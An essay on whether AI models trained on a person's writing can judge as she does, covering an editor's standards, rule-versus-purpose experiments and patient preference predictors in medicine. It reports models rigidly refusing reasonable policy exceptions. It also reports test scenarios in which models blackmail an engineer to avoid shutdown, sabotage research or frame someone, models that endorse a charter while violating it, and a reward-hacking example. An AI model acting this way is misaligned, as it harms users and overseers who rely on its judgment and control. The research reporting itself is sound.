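A person's writing contains some evidence of their judgment. The editor's published sentences are ones she decided to keep, and her editorials express opinions about what is worth reading. But the training material doesn't include the sentences she deleted. The study of celebrated authors also left out one of an author's most important judgments, which scene is worth writing, because Chakrabarty and colleagues told both the models and the human writers in detail what each passage should contain.

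A model fine-tuned on the editor's writing can imitate her prose well and still be a poor judge of submissions. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, so a simple way for the publisher to judge submissions with it would be to calculate how probable each essay is and accept the most probable ones. This would favor essays that resemble the editor's prose. If she writes short, dry editorials, the nurse's memoir would score badly however much she admired it, and a hollow imitation of her last editorial would score very well.

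He could avoid this by asking the twin for a verdict instead. To test those verdicts, he would build the twin from her writings and interviews, give it a few hundred submissions she hasn't yet seen, and record its decisions before she makes hers. Old submissions would be a poor test because a model could get many of her past decisions right by recognising what it had read. She may have mentioned those submissions in her letters, and the language model may have read the accepted ones in the magazine, whereas most of the rejected ones were never published.

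The batch should include submissions that separate style from judgment, such as a fluent imitation of her prose that lacks substance and an excellent essay in a style she never uses. As with other personal models, the publisher would compare the twin with the same model given either no information about her or a rival editor's writings, and have her judge some submissions twice. If her own writings didn't improve the predictions, the twin would have learned her style but not what she looks for in a submission.

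A few studies have come close to this, using AI twins built only from people's questionnaire answers. One of the experiments in Twin-2K-500 asked people to judge a physician's decision to operate. People thought better of the decision when the operation succeeded than when it failed, even though the successful operation had been riskier. The twins thought the decision was correct in both cases. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, twins rated ideas as less creative because they came from humans. Across all 19 studies, the correlation between twins and people was lower for outcomes that involved a positive or negative evaluation, the kind most like an editor's verdict.

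The post *AI that represents you can't be neutral* describes a test that gives a model the first half of an autobiography and asks how the person behaved or responded in the second half. One commenter objects that people usually write an autobiography late in life and all at once, so the first half already reflects what they learned later. Some of the questions also seem to test something other than judgment. In the post's main example, about the Japanese reformer Yukichi Fukuzawa, most versions of the model picked the wrong naval officer.

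The PersonaJudge experiment compared a model's verdicts with those of the person it imitated, but the model worked from that person's earlier verdicts and spoken reasons rather than their writings. None of these studies built a twin from someone's writings and then compared its verdicts on new work with that person's own. The computing needn't cost much. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81 per author on fine-tuning and generating text, so the publisher's main expense would be the weeks the editor spends reading.

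## Applying criteria and understanding why they matter

The editor cuts adverbs, and a model trained on her edits will soon do the same. Suppose the model edits the comic essay about the failed ferry company. The company's boats are late for everything for several pages, and then the writer reports that the last one "sank punctually" one morning in June. The model deletes "punctually", which removes the joke.

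The editor would keep the adverb in the ferry sentence because it supplies nearly all of the sentence's meaning. She normally cuts adverbs because she wants every word to add something, and most adverbs either repeat the meaning of the verb, as in "shouted loudly", or make up for a weak verb.

Somebody could give the model an extra rule that funny adverbs stay. But an obituary might then include the sentence "His wife, miraculously, survives him." This adverb is funny too, but the writer didn't intend the humor, so the editor cuts it. She can judge both sentences without a rule for either because she grasps the significance of her criterion, meaning that she knows what it is for.

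A trained model might also get both sentences right, even if nobody could write her judgment down as rules. Would it understand why the adverbs matter, or only reproduce what she does with them?

### An argument from purpose

Several philosophers have given reasons to think that a model would only reproduce her decisions. None of them puts it in quite this form, but their claims fit together as follows:

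1. Judging by a standard means answering to its purpose as well as applying its criteria.
2. Training fits a model to a person's verdicts or criteria.
3. Such a fit, however close, doesn't amount to grasping the purpose.
4. So a trained model applies the standard without understanding it.

Charles Taylor's essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) supports the first premise. In what Taylor calls weak evaluation, a person works out which of several things she wants more, such as a holiday in the north or one in the south. In **strong evaluation**, she also asks whether a desire is worth having, and may find it petty or cowardly. The editor might enjoy a cruel profile of a minor politician and think less of herself for enjoying it. Her standard can't just be a summary of her choices, because she uses it to criticise them.

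John Haugeland argued that understanding depends on caring. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), he considered what scientists do with a result that their theory rules out. They have to check the instruments, repeat the measurement and, if nothing else works, revise or abandon the theory. Haugeland thought that only someone committed to getting things right in this way can treat a result as correct or mistaken. The editor has that commitment. If she saw "the last of them sank" on a proof, it would bother her, and she would restore the adverb or reconsider her rule, whereas the model deletes the adverb and goes on to the next sentence.

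One objection is that people often apply criteria without understanding why they matter. A junior copy-editor may cut adverbs for years because the style guide requires it, and few people who object to split infinitives could explain what the rule is for. We would still say that the copy-editor judges sentences, and perhaps that he judges them well.

A defender of the first premise can answer that blind application works only because somebody else understands the criteria. The person who wrote the style guide hears about the ruined jokes and changes the guide. This seems right, but it weakens the conclusion. A trained model could be like the junior copy-editor, who handles ordinary sentences competently but depends on someone else for the unusual ones. The premise is more convincing as a claim about the editor's own standard, which includes her ability to see when a criterion no longer serves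 its purpose.

### Reckoning and reasons

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who drew heavily on Haugeland, makes the best-known case for the second premise in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present computers do **reckoning**, which ranges from arithmetic to the pattern-finding of modern machine learning. He thinks it can be extremely powerful. **Judgment**, in his sense, is deliberate thought by someone who is committed to understanding the world correctly and takes responsibility for acting on the result. A reckoning system works with representations, such as words and scores, but people have to check them against the things they represent.

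A reward model trained on the editor's picks seems to fit this description. Training reduces the error in predicting which essay she chose, but no step checks whether readers could rely on the essay.

But language models also train on reasons. Stephen King warned in *On Writing* (2000) that the road to hell is paved with adverbs, and their training text presumably includes many explanations of why he was right or wrong. The publisher could add the editor's own explanations to it. So the second premise is true of Goldberg's formulas, which were fitted only to clinicians' ratings, but not of language models in general.

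Smith could reply that a model can learn to reproduce the reasons in its training text without understanding them, just as a student can memorise the explanation of a proof without following it. If Smith is right, training on reasons doesn't help, and the argument depends entirely on the third premise.

### What understanding consists of

A close fit can still miss the purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that earned rewards in a video game by collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and this worked perfectly until somebody moved the coin.

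This shows that a fit can miss the purpose, but the third premise is that a fit never amounts to grasping it. Alison Hills gives a more general argument in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). Someone who learns from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Even if the friend also tells her the reason, she may only be able to repeat it. For Hills, a person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She can also do this for similar cases in which the reasons are slightly different.

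Hills was explaining why people shouldn't simply defer to others on moral questions, but her account also suggests a way to resist the third premise. If understanding is a set of abilities, a system that had all of them would seem to understand. Functionalists about understanding accept this conclusion. Daniel Dennett, for instance, argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that comprehension is built out of competences and comes in degrees.

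In the editor's case, the relevant competences for a model would be explaining, extending and revising her standard. Explaining it means giving the reason for keeping "punctually" and cutting "miraculously". Extending it means applying the same concern to cases the criterion doesn't cover, for example by cutting a caption that only describes what anyone can see in the photograph. Revising it requires noticing when a criterion has lost its purpose. Suppose the magazine's 8,000-word limit exists only because paper is expensive. If the magazine goes online-only, someone who understands the limit will ask whether to keep it.

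John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) contains the most famous objection to accounts of this kind. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside think a native speaker is answering, but the man doesn't understand a word. One reply is that the man is only part of the system, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than forty years.

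### What a test could settle

If understanding a standard means being able to explain, extend and revise it, the publisher can test whether a model understands the editor's standard by giving it unusual sentences and seeing what it does. If understanding also requires caring or experience, the same tests can show that a model doesn't understand the standard, but not that it does.

Part of caring is testable too. Someone who cares about a standard looks for failures without being asked, gives something up to meet it, and objects to instructions that would undermine it. The publisher could check whether a model does these things, but not whether anything matters to the model itself. Taylor made this the central question in "The Concept of a Person" (1985), arguing that things matter to agents, while a machine has purposes only in relation to the people who build and use it.

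Haugeland and Dennett could therefore agree about every adverb a model would cut, and every word of its explanations, and still disagree about whether it understood. That disagreement wouldn't affect the contents of next month's issue, which depend on the model's cuts and explanations.

### Whether a judge must experience the work

A separate argument about experience applies only to aesthetic judgment. In the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980), Richard Wollheim formulated what he called the Acquaintance Principle, which holds that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can't pass them on to another except within narrow limits. If a friend tells you that a film is beautiful, you can reasonably decide to see it, but it would be odd to tell others that it is beautiful before you have seen it. By this principle,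 a model that has never been moved or bored by an essay can't judge the essay to be good, even if it predicts the editor's verdict every time.

One reply is that a model has more contact with an essay than you have with a film you've only heard about, because it processes every word. Philosophers who discuss the principle often allow that a good reproduction can stand in for a painting, and an essay doesn't even need a stand-in, since the text is the work. Wollheim's defenders would answer that processing a text isn't experiencing it, which raises again the question of whether anything matters to the model.

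The principle also has apparent counterexamples. Someone who has loved ten of a composer's quartets has good reason to think, before hearing the eleventh, that it is beautiful. And a description is arguably enough to appreciate the wit of Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* (1917), an ordinary urinal submitted to an exhibition.

Robert Hopkins, in "How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony" (2011), suggests another reading of the principle. Perhaps other people's reports can give us knowledge of a work's beauty, but a norm forbids us to base our own opinion on them. If so, a model's verdict could be excellent evidence that an essay is good without being an aesthetic judgment, and that evidence might be enough for the publisher.

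Many of the editor's decisions aren't aesthetic. Whether to run the farm workers' story depends on how reliable it is and what could happen to the workers. The Acquaintance Principle is a bigger problem for a model judging the nurse's memoir, because the editor presumably accepted it for how its first two pages affected her. A model can learn from her decisions which pages tend to have that effect. But if it has no reactions of its own, it may be unable to judge a new kind of writing until some people have read it and responded.

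### When the wording and the purpose conflict

Legal philosophers have long discussed cases in which following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) uses such cases to test language models. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions by unruly pets. In one version, a blind man brings a well-trained guide dog, which the wording forbids but the purpose doesn't. In another, a customer brings a naughty monkey, which defeats the purpose but isn't a dog. In two more, the wording and the purpose agree.

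The other three of the four rules concerned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. The researchers asked 115 people how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule, and ran each of four language models 240 times on the same task. Half of the comparison used stories that had been online for years, and the other half used new ones written after the models' training data ended. The new stories replaced the guide dog and the monkey with a service dog and a squawking parrot.

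Both the wording and the purpose affected the answers of people and all four models. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones. The researchers hadn't predicted this shift, but all four models shifted in the same direction. A model that had only memorised published answers to the old stories would be unlikely to do that. In later experiments, which brought the total to 13 models, sensitivity to wording and purpose persisted despite changes to the instructions and the answer scale.

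These results are good evidence against rote memory but weaker evidence that the models would understand the purpose of the editor's criterion. A service dog is very close to a guide dog, and "no vehicles in the park" has been a standard example in legal philosophy since the 1950s. More importantly, each story included the purpose of the rule. The editor's archive mostly doesn't include the purpose of her edits, so a model would have to work out why she cuts adverbs.

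Models did much worse when researchers asked them to decide what to do. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 language models policies with awkward cases. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn; 72.7% of people would process the return. In another, a friend has asked you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01; 92.3% of people would buy it.

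The models nearly always refused to make exceptions. The researchers tested six scenarios at ten levels of severity each, for a total of 60 cases. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 cases, and less often than Google's, which were the most flexible, in 48. People also considered the size of the exception. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it, while the models tended to refuse both.

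A model can be strict without having missed the point. A model that acts for a company may have learned to defer to the company's policy, and some limits exist so that nobody has to consider exceptions. But the explanations were poor too. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason about consequences, it refused to spend the extra cent because doing so might upset the friend and damage trust. When they told it to reason about virtues, it refused for the sake of integrity. It seems to have found reasons to support whatever the policy required. The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, and their successors may be more flexible.

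Models also apply criteria differently for reasons that have nothing to do with purpose. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares what happens when a language model checks a scenario against one rule and when it checks the scenario against the same rule in a list of 57. The models found fewer violations when they had the full list. What a rule is for doesn't depend on how many other rules are printed beside it. (People aren't immune to this sort of thing. The workers who judged school meals reported fewer forbidden features when they knew that they were enforcing a code.)

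### Training on explanations

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also tried to make the models more flexible. Telling them to use an ethical theory had little effect, and having them reason step by step helped slightly. Fine-tuning them on people's decisions and explanations worked much better than either method, and better than fine-tuning on yes-or-no decisions alone. Fifty explained examples were enough to bring OpenAI's models closer to people's decisions, even in scenarios unrelated to the training examples.

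An explanation such as "it wasn't the customer's fault" contains far more information than a yes, so it isn't surprising that models learn more from fifty explanations than from fifty labels. The gain on new scenarios is more interesting, but it would show a better grasp of purpose only if the tuned models still refused where people refuse, as with the delivery 15 miles away. A model that had merely become more lenient would also get the flour case right.

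Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to train a model on reasons. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a long document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic generally favours good judgment over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it includes. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone build biological weapons. Claude is supposed to obey these even when it meets a persuasive argument for an exception.

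One of the constitution's examples is similar to the editor's adverbs. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might learn the intended habit, or it might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself at the expense of the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand the considerations well enough to work out the rules for itself. On a functional account of understanding, a model that could do this would understand the rules.

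OpenAI has a comparable document for its models, the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as covering both background values and "explicit, legible rules" that people can examine and question. Both companies use rules and reasons but emphasize them differently.

### What the explanations changed

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, as the company had hypothesized when discussing the constitution. Using both seemed to work best. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in a longer post with the same title.

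Researchers measured how often a model did something seriously wrong in three kinds of fictional scenario. In one, the model learns from a company's email that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other two give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations.

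| Training examples | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The second and third rows are the closest to a direct comparison between training on verdicts and training on reasons. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples. To get the reasons, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to think carefully and be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training.

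The examples of advice are better evidence that the model learned something general. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, which is very different from controlling an email account, as the AI does in the test. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on the larger set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from its training.

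The difference between the second and third rows could have other explanations. The extra instructions told the AI to respect rules and defer to people, so the examples may have taught deference as well as reasons. A model that has learned to discuss the ethics of a situation before acting may also choose better just because it has considered more options. The last row shows that reasons alone aren't enough. The unrewritten advice barely helped, though it probably contained reasons too, since it came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

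Kutasov and colleagues tested the constitution more directly by training models on documents about it and on stories about AIs that behave well, with narration explaining the characters' decisions. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Similarly, a student may be able to describe the editor's views accurately without sharing them.

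A commenter on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objects that nobody knows whether the model learned ethical values or something that merely correlated with them in training, which is the same problem as with the coin. These experiments make some of the cruder substitutes less likely, because the test scenarios differ so much from the advice and the stories. But they can't rule out every substitute, and Anthropic was testing its own products with its own measures.

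### Reciting a reason without acting on it

Outside Anthropic, the results have been less encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment in which one copy of a model read about 230,000 documents about AIs that resist a temptation, including why they resist. Another copy read documents in which the AIs give in. The two copies differed as expected on questions much like the documents. After both were trained on math and coding problems, the difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. On some tests, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the documents were fictional scenarios rather than an account of the model's own principles, but it shows that text containing reasons doesn't always have a lasting effect.

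Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority to crews that have had less work. Other models read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which the crew with priority under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

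Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The models then followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, they still described it correctly and endorsed it about as often as before.

This result is less alarming for the publisher than it looks, even though its editor must have made more than 2% of her decisions against her own stated reasons. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so every example that could distinguish them favoured the cheapest crew. The editor's archive would contain plenty of decisions that distinguish between motives and agree with her reasons. The charter was also a weak reason, because the documents explained that a clerk's aim is to apply it exactly, which is how the junior copy-editor regards the style guide.

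The gap between what the models endorsed and what they did matters more for the argument about understanding. In another version of the experiment, where models reasoned in writing before they chose, they sometimes quoted the charter and still picked the cheapest crew. So a good explanation is poor evidence of understanding unless the model's decisions follow it. The same is true of people, though we usually have a longer record of their decisions.

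Baines and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026) that separates a choice from the reason for it. Some models read documents that link a liking for cream cheese to its being affordable, and others read documents that link it to America. Then the models trained on the same examples of preferring cream cheese. If the documents taught a reason, the identical examples should make the first group value affordability more in general and the second group value America more. The documents might have this effect without any examples, so the researchers calculated

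(documents and examples − examples only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is how strongly the model favours affordability or America. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Across six models and two reasons, six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Teaching a reason sometimes changed what a model took from the same choices, but not reliably.

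Documents explaining a model's principles gave some protection against bad training examples. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of a model's good examples with ones that contradicted its principles, then tested it for harmful behaviour. The rate of harmful choices rose from 6% to 31% if the model had first been trained on the documents, and was 65% if it had not. When they replaced 20% of the examples, the model trained on the documents made harmful choices as often as it had before any of this training.

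It also isn't clear that a model has to learn the reasons as text. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved its behaviour in areas it hadn't trained on, and that the improvement held up when people tried to undermine it. Perhaps a model can work out what the criteria have in common from varied enough examples, without being told the reasons.

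### Testing a model of the editor

None of these experiments taught a model one person's reasons and then tested it on cases where following her criterion would defeat its purpose. The people who explained their exceptions were a crowd of strangers, and a company wrote the constitution. Stated reasons did improve predictions of individual annotators' choices, but the researchers did not try to choose test cases that separate criteria from their purposes.

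To run the missing experiment, the publisher could train one model on the editor's edits and a second on the same edits with her explanations, then give both a set of new sentences. Some would contain adverbs the sentence needs, some would contain adverbs that are unintentionally funny, and others would be ordinary sentences with useless adverbs. He would need the ordinary sentences because a model that had simply stopped cutting adverbs would get "punctually" right. The editor would mark all the sentences before seeing either model's answers.

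He should then change the purpose but keep the criterion the same. Suppose the magazine starts an edition for people learning English, and the editor tells both models that these readers find short, literal sentences easiest. She might now cut "punctually" after all, since a learner could take it for a mistake, and keep "loudly" after "shouted", because it helps explain a verb the reader may not know. Neither decision is in her archive, so a model that made both must have inferred them from what she told it about the readers.

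## Letting a model decide in a person's place

Suppose the editor has a stroke and can no longer communicate. The publisher could let her model choose the essays for the next issue, and if it chose badly, the magazine would be dull for a month. Her doctors face a more serious decision about whether to restart her heart if it stops. She left no instructions, and someone suggests asking a model of her about this too.

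Bioethicists have argued for years about letting a model decide for a patient. They ask how well a model could predict the patient's choice and whether its prediction could ever count as her own decision. The second question is about the model's authority to stand in for her, which doesn't automatically increase with its accuracy.

### Deciding as the patient would

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors usually consult a surrogate, often a close relative. Under the standard of **substituted judgment**, the surrogate should try to make the decision the patient would have made. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes the surrogate's job as communicating what the patient would have wanted, not making the decision. Even if the editor's sister wants her kept alive at any cost, the sister should tell the doctors what the editor would have wanted.

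Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful, and some patients have nobody who knows them well enough to predict what they would want.

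Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool called the Patient Preference Predictor. It would draw on large surveys in which people say what treatment they would want and give facts such as their age and sex. If 80% of women like the editor said they would refuse resuscitation after a severe stroke, the tool would predict that she would refuse it.

Critics objected that such a tool describes other people. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares using it to sentencing criminals by statistics. A judge should consider what makes this offender likely to reoffend, not how often people of the same race do. Similarly, a decision about resuscitating the editor should depend on what would lead *her* to want it or not.

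Brian Earp and colleagues responded to this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own data, such as emails, blog posts, health records and interviews, and then asking it what she would want. The model, which they call a P4, would be a digital twin for medical decisions. Sharadin assumes for the sake of argument that this answers the objection about statistics, but criticises the P4 on other grounds.

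### Jokes, old opinions and gaps in the record

A person's emails contain jokes, passing moods and opinions she has since abandoned. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that fine-tuning removes the context a reader would need to recognise them. The model is trained on the words of a message, but not on whether she was joking, angry or writing fifteen years ago.

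Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt this, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she was afraid they would judge her. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often, which is the one she had begun to doubt.

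The problem is worse if the record contains nothing relevant. The model will still generate an answer from patterns in its general training, so it becomes a population-based predictor without looking like one. It might output "please just let me go" in the patient's own style, and her family could easily take that as a message from her.

Marchegiani concludes that a P4 is unnecessary when the record contains clear evidence, because people could read the evidence themselves, and unhelpful when it doesn't. She proposes software that searches the record and shows the family and doctors what the patient wrote for and against the treatment, with dates and sources. They would then weigh the statements themselves. But a search for the editor's views on life support could also invade her privacy by revealing her affair to her sister.

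Quoting the patient is clearly better than asking a model if she made one plain statement a month before the accident. The advantage is less clear if she left hundreds of remarks about risk, independence and religion, none of them decisive. Her family would have to combine them, and people often combine evidence badly, as the pathologists did with their own ratings. A model could keep some of the context if developers included the date and recipient of each message in the training text. But even then, nobody could easily check which messages a particular answer depended on.

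In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to other critics who doubt that personal data is reliable. They agree that people's social media posts often misrepresent them, but point out that a P4 doesn't need social media and that people could choose in advance which records to include. They also suspect that formal planning can misrepresent people, since a patient who discusses her wishes in front of relatives may emphasise family and faith and keep quiet about wanting her freedom.

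Sharadin also objects that developers could reasonably build several versions of the editor's P4, using different emails or different ways of phrasing the question, and that these might give different answers. A doctor would need some principled way to choose one. Earp and colleagues recommend systematic testing of the prompts and note, correctly, that wording affects people's answers too. But most doctors would worry about a surrogate who gave opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, and they should also worry about a model that did so.

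### What an accuracy of 70% would mean

Developers could avoid old emails altogether by asking people questions for this purpose, as Thiha and colleagues did in August 2026 with medical dilemmas. How much a model learns from the answers seems to depend on the method. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 sample choices from simulated patients and asked it to predict other choices. It was right about 70% of the time in the main experiments. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

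In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models got little or no better at predicting a person's choices between kidney patients after seeing 20 of that person's earlier choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the person's other choices, depending on the version of the task. The 20 choices evidently contained information about the person that the language models did not use.

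Earp and colleagues cite a prototype of a patient preference predictor that reached 70.6% accuracy. Its developers, including Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4, consider this at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. Earp and colleagues also cite the interview-based twins of Park and colleagues, and write that a P4 with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates.

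That comparison is misleading because the 85% is relative to people's own consistency. The twins gave the same answer as the person only about 69% of the time, which is close to the 68% for surrogates, although the questions were very different. Even a score near 90% on that scale may not reflect anything specific to the person. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the twins built by Toubia and colleagues reached 89.0%, while a program that predicted the average answer to each question reached 92.6%.

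In medicine it matters who the errors affect. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients with some condition would refuse resuscitation and 30 would want it. A program that always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than a typical surrogate, but it is wrong about all 30 patients who would want resuscitation. If surrogates are right 68% of the time in both groups, they will correctly predict the wishes of about 20 of those 30. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the program. To justify using a P4 instead of a surrogate, its developers should show that it can recognise patients whose wishes are unusual.

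An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and a patient who recovers may have changed. Researchers therefore test surrogates and models on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions. Earp and colleagues defend this as the best available test, but they also agree with another critic, Schwan, that a P4 shouldn't always predict the choice a patient would actually make, which makes the test harder to apply. In their view, if a patient would refuse an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, the P4 should recommend it because it fits her deeper values.

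A test that compares predictions with people's stated choices would count this recommendation as an error. The developers would need another way to tell which of her choices reflect her values and which come from fear or weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, because the same behaviour can be divided into aims and mistakes in many ways. Almost everyone would divide the needle case the same way, but it is much harder to say whether a fear of depending on other people is a symptom to disregard or a value to respect.

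### Right every time for the wrong reasons

Suppose researchers build a model that predicts patients' decisions from their takeaway orders and the films they watch, and its predictions match the choices of all 10,000 people in a test. Should doctors follow it?

The model's predictions may not stay accurate. The editor orders Chinese food because the restaurant is downstairs, and if it closes, the model might change its prediction about life support. To be right in every possible situation, including one where she changed her mind last night and told nobody, the model would have to change its prediction whenever her reasons changed her decision. It couldn't do that from her takeaway orders. So a model could be right in every tested case for the wrong reasons, but to be right in every possible case, it would have to track her reasons somehow, or track something that always changed with them.

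Starke and Jox would object to doctors using a model that nobody can explain, even if it were always right. They hold that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind her preferences, and that this depends on a rich experience of her as a person. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery. His family may not know why he chose that figure, but if they care about his autonomy, it still helps them to know that he chose it.

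This seems right as far as evidence is concerned. If the model is never wrong, ignoring it means giving some people treatment they would have refused and withholding it from others who would have wanted it. Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to examine, such as an email in which a man said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. But a language model can produce a convincing reason that had no effect on its answer, so someone should at least check that the email exists.

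Marchegiani recounts a different objection from Annoni, who argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires more than the right outcome, because autonomy also includes taking part in the decision. For Annoni, the patient must have expressed her preference through some act of self-determination.

A correct prediction that someone would consent isn't consent. If the editor were awake and a model that is never wrong predicted that she would agree to an operation, her surgeon would still have to ask her. He would learn nothing from her answer, but operating without it would wrong her because the decision is hers.

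Once the patient is unconscious, the surgeon can't ask her, and neither the model's prediction nor her sister's is her own decision. So Annoni's objection is a reason to look for decisions she made earlier, not to prefer relatives to models. Marchegiani suggests that a long exchange of messages in which a patient concludes that she wants to donate her organs could count as such a decision.

### Giving a model authority

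The editor could have settled who would decide for her by appointing someone. If she had signed a document naming her sister as her proxy, her sister's decisions would have an authority that a stranger's wouldn't, even if the stranger could better predict what the editor would choose. She might have picked her sister because she expected her to predict those choices accurately, but she might also have wanted someone who loves her to decide, even if the decision differed from her own.

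In principle, a patient could authorise a model in the same way. A more cautious suggestion, which Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style, is to have a P4 draft her instructions while she can still read them. She could correct and approve the draft, which would turn the model's prediction into her own decision. But she might approve twenty pages without thinking about them, as people often do with contracts.

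Somebody must also supervise an authorised model. While the editor is well, she can overrule the model that sorts her submissions and answer for its mistakes, but she can do neither when she is too ill to make decisions. Earp and colleagues want doctors and surrogates to remain responsible and to treat the P4 as one more source of evidence. One of their reviewers worried that families might feel obliged to follow it anyway. The editor's sister, for example, would need unusual confidence to disagree with a model trained on the editor's own words. Earp and colleagues accept that this could happen and recommend small, carefully controlled trials to check for such pressure.

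The law may limit the authority even of a proxy the patient chose, and it would be hard to justify giving a model more. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients in Singapore can appoint a legally binding proxy, but doctors deciding about resuscitation have to consider the patient's best interests and don't have to follow the proxy's instructions.

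Some patients have nobody close to them who could decide. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers on that study, says in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that for a growing number of people, the honest comparison is between AI and either a stranger or nothing. For these patients, a prediction only slightly better than a stranger's guess could be worth having, provided the stranger knows how weak the prediction is.

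### The model stays the same while she changes

Suppose the editor recovers and returns to work after a year. She has lost patience with elegant essays about illness and has started to like short, practical pieces she used to reject. The model still applies last year's standard. Earp and colleagues mention this stability as an advantage, since human memory changes over time and a trained model doesn't, though they add that a consistent model can still be wrong.

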